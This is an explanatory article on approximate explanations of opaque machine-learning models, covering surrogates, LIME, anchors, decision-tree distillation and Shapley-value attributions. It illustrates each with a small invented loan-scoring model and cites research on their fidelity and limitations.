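# Approximate explanations of opaque machine-learning models

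## Opaque models and what an approximate explanation is

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and email services use them to discard spam. Many of these models are opaque because they contain so many interacting numbers that nobody, including the engineers who built them, can follow how an input leads to an output. An approximate explanation is a simpler account of such a model that people can understand but that matches the model only in part. The field that produces these accounts is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

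A model's features are the pieces of information it takes as input. For a loan, these might be the applicant's income, debts and payment record. Its output is a prediction, which may be a category, a probability or a score. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it combines the features. In supervised learning, which most of the literature on explanation deals with, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs. A separate decision rule often turns the prediction into an action, as when a spam filter discards every message whose predicted probability of being spam is above a set limit.

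Engineers normally judge a trained model by its accuracy on examples they held back from training. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that this check needs only predictions and correct answers, so people who also ask for an explanation presumably want something that accuracy cannot supply. The paper's later magazine version gives an example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, a model may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still do well on held-back photographs of the same kind.

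### A lending model with three features

A small invented model makes the definitions easier to pin down. It scores loan applicants on income, debt and whether they have a late payment on record, with amounts in thousands:

score = income − debt − 20 (the last term only if the applicant has a late payment AND debt above 10)

The lender approves any application that scores at least 20. Ada has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and a late payment. Her income minus her debt is 25, which would be enough, but the model deducts 20 because she has a late payment and her debt is over the limit of 10. Her score is 5, so the lender refuses her. The score is the prediction, and the pass mark of 20 is the decision rule. The parameters are the weights on income and debt (plus one and minus one), the deduction of 20 and the debt limit of 10.

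If the formula is hidden, Ada learns only that the lender has refused her. Someone with access to the system can enter other applicants' details and get their scores, but cannot see the formula.

This model is hard to summarise mainly because of the word AND. A late payment lowers Ada's score by 20 points but would not change the score of an applicant with a debt of 8, so no single number describes the effect of a late payment. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction. Large models contain many interactions, which is a large part of why they are hard to summarise.

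According to Lipton, the American scoring company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason in its technical report. This fairly simple method adds up weighted features, here including debt ratio and the number of late payments, and converts the sum into a probability.

### Why people cannot follow a model

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The people concerned may lack the technical knowledge to understand them. The opacity may also come from the way machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they have to run.

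The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing a model ends secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for missing technical knowledge, but neither does much about scale. A deep neural network is made of many layers of simple arithmetic units that feed one another. If an engineer published every parameter of one, readers would have millions of interdependent numbers and still not know why it refused a particular loan. By contrast, the model Ada's lender uses is opaque only because the lender hides it, and one line of text would make it clear. The definition of a black box in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) covers both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that somebody owns and keeps private. The example uses a private model to stand in for a complicated one, which lets anyone check an explanation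 of it against the real formula.

### What it would mean for a model to be transparent

A model is transparent, rather than opaque, if people can inspect it and understand how it actually works. Lipton found that writers used the term "transparency" for at least three different properties.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Anyone can do this for Ada with a pencil. How much time is reasonable is a matter of judgement, but human patience varies only so much, so Lipton concluded that no type of model is simulatable by nature. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, becomes too large for a person to work through once it has thousands of them, and a very deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) may be harder to grasp than a compact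 neural network. However, following one case from the top of a tree to its end can be quick even when the complete tree is enormous.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state, as the debt limit of 10 does. Models that use anonymous or heavily processed features fail this test, even if their arithmetic is simple. Even a weight that a person can interpret may mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

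Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with unseen data. Deep learning offered no such guarantee when he wrote. Belle and Papantonis's *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and the later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead apply the term to the procedure by which a trained model reaches its output. A model that finds the most similar past case and copies its outcome easily meets this definition. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt reserves the broader word "transparency" for information about how people design, test and govern a system. Calling a model transparent therefore tells readers little unless the writer specifies which property is meant.

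An interpretable model is simple enough in form for people to read and follow directly, so it needs no separate explainer. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

### Explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model that a separate procedure produces after training. Some of these explanations are written in sentences, some highlight the influential parts of an image, and some list similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these tumours, which were malignant"). Their great practical attraction is that engineers can keep their most accurate model. People mostly explain themselves this way too, and Lipton noted that the process by which a person decides may be quite separate from the process by which they explain the decision. An explanation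 of a model can likewise be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what the output depends on.

A local explanation covers one prediction and its surroundings, while a global explanation covers the whole model. For applicants close to Ada, with a late payment and a debt above 10, the statement "score equals income minus debt minus 20" is exactly right. For someone with the same income and record as Ada but a debt of 9, it gives 11, while the model gives 31. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that a feature can matter a great deal locally and little globally, or the reverse. They also conceded that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and asked instead that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

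A model-agnostic method needs no knowledge of what is inside the model. It gives the model inputs, records the outputs and builds an explanation from those pairs, so it works on any model that can be queried. Other methods use the internal structure of a particular type of model, usually to save computation or to find things that the outputs alone do not reveal.

Much of the field treats an explanation as a second model. Lundberg and Lee define an "explanation model" as any interpretable approximation of the original model. Such a model is called a surrogate when it is fitted to reproduce the opaque model's outputs. This differs from ordinary speech, where an explanation answers a question about why something happened. As Mittelstadt recommends, a surrogate is better treated as a tool that people can use to work out such answers.

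*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares surrogates to the approximate models used in science. Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales, but engineers can rely on it for most work because they know roughly where it fails. A surrogate involves a similar trade-off between simplicity, the range of cases it covers and its accuracy on those cases. Improving one generally means giving up some of the others. Mittelstadt and his co-authors worry that people who receive a surrogate are seldom told where it stops working. The formula that fits Ada, for example, holds only for late payers with debts above 10, and can mislead anyone who doesn't know that.

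### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Engineers want to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number turned out to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on this dataset could score well in tests but be useless in a new hospital. The problem would be hard to spot from predictions alone, but might be obvious from a list of influential features with the patient number near the top. Belle and Papantonis describe risk analysts and regulators with a similar aim, who challenge a model before or after its release.

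People who use a model's advice to make decisions must instead judge whether to follow it in a particular case. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about medicine and the patient. At that point she does not need to know much about the model's general properties, but she does need some sense of when it tends to be wrong.

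People affected by a model's decisions also have questions, and Mittelstadt and colleagues give two: whether the treatment is fair, and what they could do differently to get a better result next time. After being refused a loan, Ada may accept the decision and look for steps that would get her approved later, which is recourse. Or she may believe that the late payment on her record belongs to somebody else and demand that the lender reverse the decision, which is contestation. An explanation that lists easy ways to raise her score could help her with recourse but leave the false record uncorrected.

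*Explanation User Interfaces*, a literature review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), reports that the presentation of explanations to users is often an afterthought.

### From rule traces to XAI

Early expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules written by hand, could explain themselves by printing the rules they had used. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that advised on treating infections, could show how it had reached a conclusion and why it was asking a question. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected this to make experts more willing to accept a program's advice. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) noted, however, that each response accurately described only part of the reasoning, and that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to call up all the rules involved. Neural networks had no rules to print, so Craven and Shavlik (1995),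 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a trained network and grew a decision tree that imitated its answers. The approach spread in the following decades, and two methods became standard references. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around a single prediction. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme that made the abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, widely known. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The teams pursued neural networks with more explainable internal features, models that are interpretable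 from the start, and approximate models inferred from a black box by experiment. Researchers have disputed since at least 2018 whether such approximate models are worth building at all for high-stakes decisions.

### Approximating behaviour and approximating mechanism

Mittelstadt distinguishes a model's behaviour (the outputs users can see) from its functionality (the calculations inside it). An explanation can approximate either one well without approximating the other well.

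Suppose a second lender's program deducts 20 points from everyone with a late payment, then gives the 20 points back to those whose debt is 10 or less. Every applicant gets the same score as they would from Ada's lender, so no number of test applicants could distinguish the two programs. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced one program's scores would also perfectly reproduce the other's. But the statement "a step in the program restores 20 points to people with small debts" is true only of the second program. To find that out, an engineer has to look inside the program, or at least switch off parts of it and see what changes.

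A claim about a model's behaviour is false if any applicant in the range it covers has an actual score that differs from the stated one by more than the claim allows. Even if every output matches, a claim about mechanism is false if the part it names does something else. Most post-hoc methods make claims about behaviour, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that people who read them as accounts of how the model works will get something "locally reliable but globally misleading".

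Ada wants to know what score a smaller debt would bring, so she needs to know only how the program behaves. An engineer who plans to edit the program also needs to know what steps it contains. The second lender's program has a restoring step that Ada's lender's program lacks. If the engineer removed that step, an applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 8 and a late payment would score 7 points instead of 27 and be refused instead of approved.

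## Simpler models that imitate the opaque one

A surrogate, the simpler model that imitates an opaque one, may be a weighted sum, a set of rules, a decision tree or a short program written by a language model. Engineers train it like any other model, except that it learns from the opaque model's outputs instead of from what later happened to the applicants. If the model that rejected Ada wrongly rejects good customers, an accurate surrogate will reject them too.

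Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, computes the disagreement as an average:

disagreement = average of (surrogate's output − model's output)², over inputs drawn from a chosen distribution

Low disagreement means high fidelity. The choice of distribution matters because the same surrogate can have high fidelity on one set of inputs and low fidelity on another.

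### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, chooses its surrogate from a family of simple models. It picks the model g that makes this sum smallest:

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and x is the case. The loss L adds up the squared differences between f and g over a sample of inputs, weighting each by πx, which shrinks with distance from x. The penalty Ω grows with the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a weighted sum.

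The computation takes four steps:

1. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case. For a text it deletes words at random, for a photograph it greys out patches, and for a row in a table it draws new values.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy the weight exp(−distance²/σ²). A copy at distance σ, the width, counts about 37% as much as the original, and a copy twice as far away counts less than 2%.
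4. It fits a linear model with at most K features to the weighted outputs. The lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, selects the features, and least squares then sets their weights.

The weights from the last step are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) on a laptop in under three seconds. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

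Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features a model really uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, and limited each model to ten words per prediction so that they knew which words each prediction used. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. The result is encouraging, but these models were simple. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested showing users each explanation with an estimate of how well it fits the model.

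### Ada's refusal and the choice of neighbourhood

Suppose Ada's adviser can query the lender's model but cannot read it. He keeps her income at 40 and leaves the late payment on her record, queries the model at five different debt levels, and fits a straight line to the scores, weighting each score equally.

| Debt | Model's score | Line's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 30 | 24 |
| 15 | 5 | 13 |
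| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 25 | −5 | −9 |

The line is score = 46 − 2.2 × debt. It reproduces 91% of the variation in the scores (an R-squared of 0.91), which many analysts would call a good fit. But at a debt of 11, the line predicts a score of 21.8, which would be an approval, while the model gives 9, which is a refusal. The line's largest error in the table is at a debt of 15, the amount Ada owes.

Weighting the points by closeness makes the slope less accurate here. With a width of 5 around Ada's debt of 15, the points at 10, 15 and 20 carry nearly all the weight. The score falls by 30 over that shorter range, and the model's sudden drop accounts for 20 of that, so the slope steepens to −2.8. If the adviser queries only debts from 14 to 16, he gets a slope of exactly −1, which is the true effect of a small change in Ada's debt.

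Ada needs to pay off 5 thousand to pass, but she would draw very different advice from the two lines. The wide line reaches the pass mark of 20 at a debt of about 11.8 thousand, so she would pay off 3.2 thousand and be refused again. The narrow line, if she extends it, reaches the pass mark only when she has no debt at all. The narrow line is exact for small changes but leaves out the drop at 10 thousand, while the wide line spreads that drop over the whole range, so the right neighbourhood depends on what she wants to know.

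Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, argue that surrogates match an opaque model less well as it becomes more complex. In the worst case, the region where a very simple surrogate matches the model shrinks to a single point. They add that people most want explanations for cases near a decision boundary, where surrogates are least reliable.

### What an average can hide

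R-squared compares a surrogate with a crude rival that gives the average score every time, which for the adviser's five debts is 13. Burger's target-model skill allows any explicit reference in that role:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement ÷ reference's disagreement)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. Over the five debts in the table, the adviser's line has a skill of 0.91. Over debts of 14, 15 and 16, its skill is just below zero, so for debts close to Ada's, the line is no better than answering 13 every time.

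Burger found a milder version of this in a neural network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. He picked 50 locations on the network's decision boundary, where it gave a probability of about one half. Around each location he fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 perturbed points and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared disagreement with the network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the location, and skill fell from 0.742 to 0.258. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall average. The gap may well be smaller away from the boundary.

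*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes a related failure of LIME, in which an explanation can be accurate on average over the neighbourhood but unreliable for the inputs that share the features it lists. Those are the inputs a reader would apply it to. Engineers often average a second time when they report results. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, computes an R-squared around each case and then takes the mean over all test cases. A high mean could include many cases like Ada's.

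### The theory of LIME's coefficients

For tabular data, LIME's standard software adds a step that Ada's adviser left out. It divides each feature's values into four ranges with equal numbers of training cases and records only whether a perturbed value falls in the same range as the original. The explanation is then a statement such as "a debt between 14 and 22 lowers the score", without a slope.

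Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out which coefficients a slightly simplified version of this procedure produces when the opaque model is itself linear, which should be the easiest kind to explain. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, and features that the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. But the factor differs between features and depends on the width. In one experiment, the model was 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second, and it ignored eight others. The coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the explained case generally stays wrong however many samples LIME draws.

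Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default settings and some non-linear models. It confirms that LIME ignores features the model doesn't use, and shows that, given enough samples, an explanation depends only on the ranges a case falls into. Applicants with debts of 9 and 11 may share a range and get the same explanation, though only one of them loses 20 points for a late payment. If a border fell at 14, Ada and an applicant with a debt of 13.9 could get quite different explanations, though the lender applies the same formula to both. For models built from thresholds, such as decision trees, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that could mislead a reader. The lender's deduction depends on such a threshold.

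### Inputs that could not exist

Perturbed copies may describe impossible people, such as an applicant with a negative debt, and the surrogate is also fitted to them. Burger measured how often this happens with five numerical columns of a US census dataset, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. He added bell-curve noise to the records of 250 people, and 72.9% of the resulting copies broke a physical rule, mostly because a gain or loss became negative. For a person with no gains or losses, noise makes each figure negative half of the time, so at least one of the two is negative three times out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.2%. Copies that Burger drew from similar real records broke none of the rules.

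LIME's own sampler did much better on a different set of six columns, which excluded gains and losses. Only 0.2% of its copies were physically impossible, but a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of the copies, compared with 10.1% of real records that Burger set aside. Odd inputs do not prove that a surrogate is wrong, and an engineer testing a model's robustness may want them. For someone like Ada, though, a surrogate should describe how the lender treats applicants who could exist.

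### Stability and uncertainty are separate matters

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when someone repeats the procedure or changes it slightly. Its uncertainty is what remains unknown about it, for instance because the sample was small. An explanation can be stable and have little uncertainty but still have low fidelity. Refitting the adviser's line to the same five debts gives a slope of −2.2 every time, but the line still wrongly approves a debt of 11. Thousands more queries over the same range would reduce the uncertainty about the best line's slope, but no straight line can match the drop at 10.

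The usual test of stability is to rerun the explainer. The energy-systems framework that averages its R-squared figures also runs LIME ten times on each case with different random seeds and measures how much the coefficients vary. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) adds a check called regularity, which measures how similar the explanations of neighbouring cases are.

Burger's third experiment showed that two surrogates can imitate a model about equally well and still name different features as the most important. He explained 250 predictions of a random forest with LIME's fitting procedure, but varied how he drew the perturbed inputs. A fresh draw from the same nearby records changed the top-ranked feature in 8.0% of cases, and shuffling every column changed it in 20.4%. The average disagreement with the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. With LIME's own sampler, the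 top feature differed from the reference in 90.0% of cases and the average disagreement rose to 0.0172. This sampler differed from the others in several ways, so Burger could not attribute the change to any one difference.

Larger samples make LIME more stable but take more computation. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of samples is enough to bring the coefficients close to their long-run values. That number grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature. It also includes the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood. This factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and about 9 million at a width of 0.5. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the formula reflects a difficulty with narrow neighbourhoods, where most of LIME's copies get almost no weight.

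### Surrogates that bend

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tried to improve fidelity by changing both the sampling and the shape of the surrogate. LIME samples widely and gives distant copies little weight, while their method, HF-LIME, samples only from a ball around the case. It then fits a spline built from hinge functions, each of which is flat on one side of a point and slopes on the other. A spline with two bends near a debt of 10 could approximate the lender's drop with a steep ramp. But its pieces always join, so it would still be wrong somewhere on the ramp.

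Shrestha and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, including credit and diabetes data, with three types of opaque model and six widths. They measured the typical error (root mean squared error) on 50,000 fresh points around each case. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME seems to come from the sampling rather than the spline. The test also favoured the two newer methods, because the test points came from the same kind of ball as their training points.

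LIME did especially badly at its default width, which Shrestha and colleagues say is too large to be truly local. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, its error at that width was 0.985 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, while always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. HF-LIME had an error of 0.287, and LEMON, which fits a straight line, had an error of 0.228.

Shrestha and colleagues state that splines are about as interpretable as linear models, but they measured only error and did not ask anyone to read the results. Their error figures are also averages over a ball around the case. In data with many features, nearly all the points in such a ball lie far from its centre, so the averages barely reflect the fit right next to the case.

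### Anchors: rules with a stated range

A slope does not show where it stops applying. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed if-then rules instead. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, under which the model almost always gives the same prediction. Its coverage is the share of perturbed inputs that meet the conditions, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get this prediction.

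For Ada, one anchor is "late payment, debt above 10, income at most 50". Any applicant who meets these conditions scores below 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 and is certain to be refused, so the precision is 100%. If 120 out of 1,000 applicants meet all three conditions, the coverage is 12%. An income limit of 55 would cover more people, but it would include an applicant with an income of 53 and a debt of 11, who scores 22 and gets the loan. The anchor doesn't show what happens outside its range, so Ada cannot use it to tell whether reducing her debt to 10 would get her the loan.

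The search starts from an empty rule, which covers everyone, and adds one condition at a time. In each round, it queries the model until it can identify the ten most precise candidates with confidence, and keeps those. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach the required precision, which was 95% in these experiments.

Ribeiro and his co-authors then simulated users who applied one explanation to new cases from three datasets. Anchors led to correct predictions of the model's output 93% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME explanations applied to every case. But anchors applied to fewer cases, with coverage ranging from 28.6% down to 1.1% for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. In a study with 26 students, participants who had seen one anchor for a model of people's incomes were right every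 time they made a prediction, but they made one for only 43% of cases. With one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. Anchors seem to have helped partly because people could tell when not to guess.

Near a decision boundary, anchors become long and narrow. For one man, whose predicted probability of a high income was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. Two anchors can also contradict each other by giving different predictions for the same person. Ribeiro and his co-authors thought this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments and found such conflicts with every dataset and model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also proves that anchors with less than perfect precision can reveal nothing about a sufficiently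 complex model.

### Imitating the whole model

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, an early algorithm for building a global surrogate, turns a neural network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data in the lower branches because every split divides the training examples. TREPAN can generate examples that satisfy the conditions on a branch and use the network to classify them, so it considers at least 1,000 examples before each split. It always extends the branch with the largest estimated gain in fidelity. A split may also combine conditions, as in "at least two of these three are true".

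Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. Their trees had at most 15 branching points, and fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a task of recognising DNA sequences to 95.9% on voting records from the US Congress. On heart-disease data, fidelity was 94.1%. The tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a conventional tree grown directly from the data.

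They limited the size of the trees because some networks need very large ones for high fidelity. The lending model also needs a large tree. Among applicants without a late payment, the lender approves those whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20. This rule forms a diagonal border on a graph of income against debt, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time can follow it only in steps. If incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 60 and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 40, independently of income, a tree with a single debt limit of 20 agrees with the lender on 75% of these applicants. A tree with four end points, or leaves, can set a debt limit of 10 for incomes below 40 and 30 for higher incomes, which raises agreement to 87.5%. Eight leaves raise it to 93.75%, and each further halving of the error requires twice as many leaves.

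A weighted sum fails differently as a global surrogate. If half of all applicants have debts above 10, whatever their payment record, the best-fitting sum deducts about 10 points for a late payment, but the lender deducts either 20 points or none. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, call such averages that fit no actual group "phantom populations".

Engineers now use the term "distillation" for training one model on another's outputs. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree distilled from a controller that had learned by trial and error to switch connections in a power grid. The tree has 100 leaves and picks the controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. A random forest trained on the same controller's choices did so in only 63.3%, despite having 190,628 branching points and leaves, so a larger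 model is not necessarily more faithful. The paper suggests that the forest may have blurred the training labels, which were drawn at random from the controller's probabilities.

*ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf of the tree its own fidelity, which is the estimated probability that the opaque model makes the same prediction there. A person can then check how dependable the rule that applies to her is, which she could not learn from an overall figure such as 78.3%.

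A simpler model can agree completely with some opaque models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert any random forest or similar collection of trees into the smallest single tree that makes identical predictions. They also proved that checking whether a tree matches a collection on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Engineers therefore usually estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs.

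## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An attribution gives each input feature a number, which people usually read as the feature's importance. Importance can mean either of two quantities. A contribution is a feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the prediction for a reference input, called the baseline. A sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly.

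A feature's contribution to a prediction can differ completely from the prediction's sensitivity to that feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that has a single feature x and the output 2 − (x − 1)². In a population where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets 2, the highest possible output, so the contribution of x is +2. The sensitivity to x at that point is zero, and a person who took the +2 as advice to raise x further would lower their output.

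### Ada's refusal, shared out

The standard measure of a feature's contribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players in a game. Here the players are the features. A value function v(S) assigns a payoff to every set S of features, called a coalition. In the simplest version, the features in the coalition take Ada's values, the others take a reference applicant's values, and v(S) is the model's score for this mixture.

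The share of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, |S| is the size of the coalition, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the coalition. The first is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

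A reference applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no late payment scores 45. The table gives the eight coalition values for this applicant and for a second one, whose only difference is a debt of 15, which lowers the score to 35.

| Features with Ada's values | Reference debt 5 | Reference debt 15 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 35 |
| income | 35 | 25 |
| debt | 35 | 35 |
| late payment | 45 | 15 |
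| income, debt | 25 | 25 |
| income, late payment | 35 | 5 |
| debt, late payment | 15 | 15 |
| all three | 5 | 5 |

With the first applicant, Ada's debt lowers the score by 10 when it joins before the late payment and by 30 when it joins after it. The four coalitions that leave out debt have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its share is

(1/3 × −10) + (1/6 × −10) + (1/6 × −30) + (1/3 × −30) = −20

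The same sum gives −10 for income and −10 for the late payment. The three shares add up to −40, the gap between 45 and 5. The deduction of 20 applies only when there is both a late payment and a large debt, so the formula splits it equally between them. Debt's share also includes the 10 points deducted for a large debt alone.

With the second applicant as the comparison, the shares are −10 for income, 0 for debt and −20 for the late payment. Debt, which was the largest cause of Ada's low score in the first comparison, now contributes nothing, although the lender's formula is the same. Both answers are correct, because the first compares Ada with somebody who owes little and the second compares her with somebody who owes as much as she does.

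Ada can't work out from either answer how much debt to pay off. The calculation with the first applicant uses only debts of 5 and 15, so a lender with a debt limit of 6 or 14 would produce exactly the same shares. She would need to pay off 1 thousand under a limit of 14 and 9 thousand under a limit of 6. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) objects more generally that wherever a feature can take a third value, a model can behave differently at that value without affecting the shares.

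SHAP users usually supply a set of background data instead of one reference person, and the software averages over it. If the background consisted of the two applicants above, Ada's shares would be −10, −10 and −15, measured from an average score of 40. Molnar summed up this dependence on the background data in the subtitle of a 2025 *Mindful Modeler* post, "why height doesn't matter in the NBA", since being tall explains little in a group where nearly everyone is tall.

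Background data can also give equal values unequal shares. Suppose a model adds two features, each of which can be 1 or 2, and a person has 2 for both. If 90% of people have a 2 for the first feature and 50% for the second, the shares are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi considered this a failure to treat equal features equally. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum replied in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual result. That seems right for anyone who wants to know why a score is unusual, but the shares give no information about the weights in the model.

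### Why this division and no other

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Two players who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Lundberg and Lee's version for models uses three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get nothing. The third condition, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every coalition. Lundberg and Lee considered the condition about equal players redundant. A comment on their paper, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, disputes this. Without that condition, an engineer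 could use outside knowledge to favour some joining orders over others. Kumar and colleagues describe a method by Frye and co-authors that does this by letting causes join before their effects.

Kumar and colleagues also question the condition about adding games, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". It suits models that are sums but can give odd results for a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. For example, inputs of 1, 2 and 50 multiply to 100, and each gets a third of it. This is a defensible way to split a joint effect, but a reader who expects the largest input to have the largest share will misread it.

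The uniqueness proof also assumes that someone has already chosen a value function. It gives no reason to prefer one reference applicant over another, or one way of filling in the missing features when the background contains many people.

### Interventional and conditional averaging

Suppose a coalition contains only Ada's debt. The software must then fill in incomes and payment records. Interventional averaging takes them from everyone in the background data, whatever their debts. Conditional averaging takes them only from people whose debts match Ada's. The two methods agree if the features are independent, but they may differ here because people with large debts may well have more late payments.

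Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then used interventional averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional averages were the right quantity, and that changing them to match the definition more closely would make them worse. In their example, a model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 in half of the cases. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional averaging credits 0.25 to each input, because knowing the second reveals the first. Interventional averaging credits the full 0.5 to the first input and nothing to the second.

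They argue that the numbers entered into a program cause its output, however the real-world features are related. To find out what one input does, an engineer should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional averaging does.

Kumar and colleagues set out the case for both conditional and interventional averaging and call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional averaging can credit a feature the model doesn't use, which can be useful. For example, it can credit race when a lender's model does not receive race as an input but relies on a stand-in, such as a postcode. Interventional averaging has to query the model on combinations of inputs that could not occur. In their example, the third feature is always the product of the first two, but the procedure pairs the first two with unrelated values of the third. The model learned nothing about such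 inputs in training, but its outputs for them affect the explanation. Slack and co-authors exploited this in 2020 with models that discriminated against real people but did not discriminate on the artificial inputs that SHAP's sampler produces.

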